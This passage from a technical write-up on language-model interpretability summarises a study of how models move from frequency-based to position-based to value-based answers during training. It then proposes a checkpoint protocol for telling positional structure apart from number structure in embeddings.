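During training, a model's answers can also depend on position before they depend on value. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with GPT-2's architecture and 163 million parameters, then asked them questions such as which of two countries is larger. At each checkpoint they predicted the model's choices from how often each country had occurred in training so far, which one the prompt mentioned first, and the countries' true areas. They tested every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first or last country mentioned wouldn't be mistaken for knowledge of size.

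When sentences that teach the comparison made up 0.1% of the training data, the models went through three phases. They first chose the more frequent country, then the one in a particular position in the prompt, and from about step 2,500 increasingly the correct one. With 0.01% or none, they kept choosing by position, while with 1% they skipped the position phase. The OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and were trained without these added sentences, showed the phases in the same order, though not every phase appeared for every model and task.

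These results concern the model's answers, not the geometry of its vectors, and "position" here means first or last in a pair. But they show that a model partway through training can respond to order before it responds to quantity. They also suggest a third explanation for an ordered curve, which is frequency. Countries that are mentioned more often tend to be larger (a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms). Small numerals tend to be more common than large ones, so embeddings arranged by frequency would also be roughly in order of value.

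### A protocol for checkpoints

Separate measurements of position and number at every checkpoint can show which one an emerging curve follows.

1. **Include the untrained model, with several random seeds.** Random number embeddings have a nearly flat spectrum. For 1,000 numbers with 1,024 entries each, the strength typically varies by about 3% from one period to another, and the highest of some 500 periods is about 10% above the average. Probes on held-out numerals should score at chance. An untrained model also exposes probes with more weights than examples, like Cacioli's, because they fit its vectors just as well.

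2. **Track the position curve without numerals.** In a GPT-2-type model, the position table is enough for the input. For deeper layers or rotary models, researchers can average the residual stream at each position over sequences of random tokens.

3. **Track the number curve without differences in position**, using the embedding table for the input and a fixed-position prompt for later layers.

4. **Run probes as well as spectra.** The remainder after division by 7 is a useful control in small models, because GPT-2's number embeddings hold the last digit but not this remainder. The sinusoidal formula with 512 entries, by contrast, has circles with periods of almost exactly 7 and 10 tokens, so in a list of adjacent ascending numerals it supplies both remainders. If a probe on such a list reads both equally well, position is a likely source. The control fails in some large models, since DeepSeek-V3's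 embeddings score 84 for division by 7.

5. **Plot all checkpoints along the same directions.** Otherwise a curve can seem to turn or flip when only the view has changed. Directions from the last checkpoint avoid this, but they can miss structure that existed earlier and later disappeared, so it helps to run PCA separately at each checkpoint too.

6. **Change the position vectors at several checkpoints.** Giving all the numerals in a list the same position vector shows how much of the curve depends on position at that stage of training.

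The results for an ascending list then fall into a few patterns:

| Curve in the ascending list | Position curve | Number curve at one position | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at step 0 | Present at step 0 | Absent | Position encoding |
| Grows | Grows | Absent | Learned position signal |
| Grows | Doesn't change | Grows | Number or frequency structure |
| Grows | Grows | Grows | Unclear without step 6 or a crossed design |

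The last row is probably the most common result for a model with learned positions, because training builds both kinds of structure. Separating number from frequency in the third row requires a stronger baseline than an untrained model. A model trained on text with randomised numbers, like the one Fu and colleagues used, provides that baseline but requires a second training run.

The checkpoints also have to be close together early in training. In Chan and colleagues' models, the preference for frequent countries peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, position began to matter at about step 900. Checkpoints saved only every 1,000 steps would miss both changes.
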